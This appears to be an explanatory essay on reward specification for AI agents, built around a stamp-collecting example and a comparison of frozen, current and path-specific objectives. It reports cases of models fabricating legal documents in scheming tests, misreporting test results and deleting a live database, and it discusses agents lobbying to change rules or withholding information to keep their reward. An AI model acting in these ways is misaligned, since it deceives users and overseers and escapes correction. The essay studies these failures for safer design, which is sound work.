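If one plan in a million involves forgery, a search through 10,000 plans has about a 1 percent chance of including one. Over a hundred such searches, the chance of finding at least one plan involving forgery is about 63 percent.

The commenters agreed that an agent needs a scoring system without exploitable flaws if it scores every possible plan and picks the best. The optimist thinks capable agents won't work this way, because such a search is wasteful and fragile. The pessimist doubts that the limits of a practical search would happen to exclude the bad plans.

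The optimist seems right that an agent need not look for its own mistakes. Alex Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* develops that hope into a hypothetical account of how fairly simple techniques could train an AI to make diamonds instead of pursuing a substitute, but it does not test this account experimentally. The pessimist also seems right that more searching makes a flaw more dangerous.

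When a system pursues an institutional goal, much depends on how different the dishonest way of reaching it is from the honest way. Forging dollars takes plates, special paper and a good deal of planning that honest work doesn't require, but writing a false receipt takes almost the same steps as writing a true one. The optimist's argument therefore applies more strongly to counterfeit banknotes than to fabricated documents.

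### Models that fabricate records

Models have fabricated documents and records in tests and in ordinary use. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports findings from the evaluation group Apollo Research. In scenarios designed to reveal scheming, an early version of the model fabricated legal documents and tried in other ways to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but it advised against releasing that version. Anthropic released a later version after further training.

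Other cases involved records of work. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database. The customer, Jason Lemkin, reported that it had also generated about 4,000 fictional people and misreported test results. The research group Transluce found that a pre-release version of o3 often described running code it had no way to run, and invented further details when users questioned it.

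Claudius produced something closer to a false approval. During its first stint as a shopkeeper, in spring 2025, it became convinced that it was human. It then made notes of a meeting that never happened, in which Anthropic's security team supposedly explained that someone had modified it to believe this as an April Fool's joke.

In Andon Labs' simulation, a model invented price histories while bargaining, which could get it a better deal, but Claudius's invented meeting may have been plain confusion. Apollo's scenarios were deliberately extreme, so they show what the early version could do but not how often it would do it for an ordinary customer.

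The cases still weaken the hope that a model will avoid fabrication because it has learned to do real work. If the people or programs that graded its training sometimes accepted a convincing false report, training would have shaped the model's plans, as the optimist expects, but it would have reinforced false reporting as well as real work.

### Why stamps are harder than diamonds

Researchers often use making diamonds as an example of a goal because a diamond is easy to define. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* explains that what counts as a diamond is physically clear. An agent might make fake diamonds or fool an inspector, but a speech or vote cannot turn glass into diamond.

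An agent with the goal of collecting stamps can change the rules for what counts as a stamp, and a single change can affect any number of objects. Modi's announcement invalidated most of India's cash in one night, and another announcement could have reversed that. Buying a million stamps costs more than buying a thousand, but changing the rules takes about the same effort for either number.

Suppose that a lobbying campaign to readmit old stamps would cost £50,000 and was certain to succeed. An agent that needs n stamps could buy new ones at £1.25 each or campaign and buy old ones at 5p each. Campaigning is cheaper when

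> 50,000 + 0.05n < 1.25n, or n > about 41,700

An agent that needs 1,000 stamps would buy them, while one that needs a million would save about £1.15 million by campaigning. A fixed, modest goal is therefore much safer than "obtain as many valid stamps as possible", which always makes the campaign worthwhile eventually.

A human employee given the same instruction would understand that it didn't authorize bribery or a campaign to rewrite postal law. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) explain this by comparing an AI's reward function to a contract. No contract covers every situation, because its writers can't foresee everything, some terms are too costly to draft, and courts can't verify some conditions. Laws and customs supply many of the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to learn how people use these sources to fill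 the gaps.

Their comparison also suggests caution about strong rewards. If an employer can measure only one of two tasks, a large bonus for that task may make the employee neglect the other. A company that can count stamps easily but can't easily check where they came from might do better to reward the count less.

The contract analogy works well for printing, hacking and lying, since laws already prohibit them. It works less well against rule changes, because an agent that can influence the law can also influence the missing terms of its own instructions.

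### Frozen, current and path-specific rules

Designers can deal with this by specifying which version of the rules the agent should follow. Let V(a, r) be the number of valid stamps the agent would hold after a course of action a if rules r applied. Let r₀ be the rules when it starts, r(a) the rules that result from its actions, and r(b) the rules that would have resulted from a baseline in which it left them alone. Three possible goals are:

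> frozen rules: V(a, r₀)
>
> current rules: V(a, r(a))
>
> path-specific: V(a, r(b))

Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed the general form of the third in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call parts of the world "delicate" if an agent shouldn't use them as a means to its goal, and they give the agent credit only for effects that don't pass through those parts. Here the postal rules are the delicate part.

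The differences appear when the agent starts just after old stamps have become invalid. In the third and fourth cases below, assume that Royal Mail wouldn't otherwise have made them valid again.

| What happens | Frozen | Current | Path-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent buys 1,000 barcoded stamps | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| It buys 1,000 old stamps, and Royal Mail readmits them for its own reasons | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
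| It buys 1,000 old stamps and gets them readmitted by inventing a customer survey | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| It buys 1,000 old stamps and openly petitions Royal Mail, which agrees | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| It buys 1,000 barcoded stamps, and Royal Mail withdraws that kind for its own reasons | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The "current" column also shows how many of the stamps are really valid at the end. (In the survey case, that assumes nobody has yet overturned the decision.)

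Frozen rules give the agent no reason to lobby, but they leave out every later lawful reform. In the last case, the agent would earn full credit for a thousand worthless stamps. The designers could update the rules from time to time, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that an agent that expects people to rewrite its reward might withhold information to preserve the original one. An agent holding withdrawn stamps, for example, would gain by not telling the designers about the withdrawal.

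Designers could also freeze a higher rule, such as "whatever Royal Mail lawfully decides", so that reforms would count automatically. But this is nearly the same as following current rules, because the agent could again benefit from influencing Royal Mail. The higher the frozen rule is in the chain of authority, the more reforms the agent can follow and the more decisions it has a reason to influence.

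Current rules always give the right count, but they reward the invented survey as much as an honest purchase. They also reward an agent for obstructing changes to the rules. If Royal Mail planned to withdraw barcoded stamps, an agent holding a thousand of them would gain by stopping the plan, even if the plan was sensible.

The path-specific goal removes both incentives. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that Royal Mail will readmit old stamps on its own, and a petition would raise it to 60 percent. Under current rules, petitioning increases the expected number of valid stamps from 200 to 600, a gain worth £500 at £1.25 each. Under the path-specific goal, the expected number is 200 either way, so the agent gains nothing by petitioning.

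But somebody has to estimate that 20 percent, which nobody can observe once the agent has acted. The designers also have to choose the paths carefully. An honest purchase changes Royal Mail's register too, so they need to give credit for entries that result from a sale and deny it for those that result from hacking. An agent with no incentive to change the rules might still change them by accident, for example by buying so many stamps that Royal Mail introduces a limit.

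The petition is the hardest case to judge because it is lawful and open and may produce a good reform, yet it gets the same zero reward as the invented survey. That is acceptable if zero means only that the agent gets no reward, not that the stamps are void. An agent that took zero to mean void would tell the company that its readmitted stamps were worthless and spend another £1,250 on new ones. The agent's reports and purchases should therefore follow the current rules, while its training reward should ignore any change it caused to those rules.

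The company can still decide to petition and ask the agent to draft the letter as a separate task, with no reward that depends on the outcome. Royal Mail would then know who wanted the change. It dropped Christmas stamps from its swap scheme after hearing from customers. If thousands of stamp agents had also written in, each to improve its own count, Royal Mail would have struggled to find out what its customers wanted.
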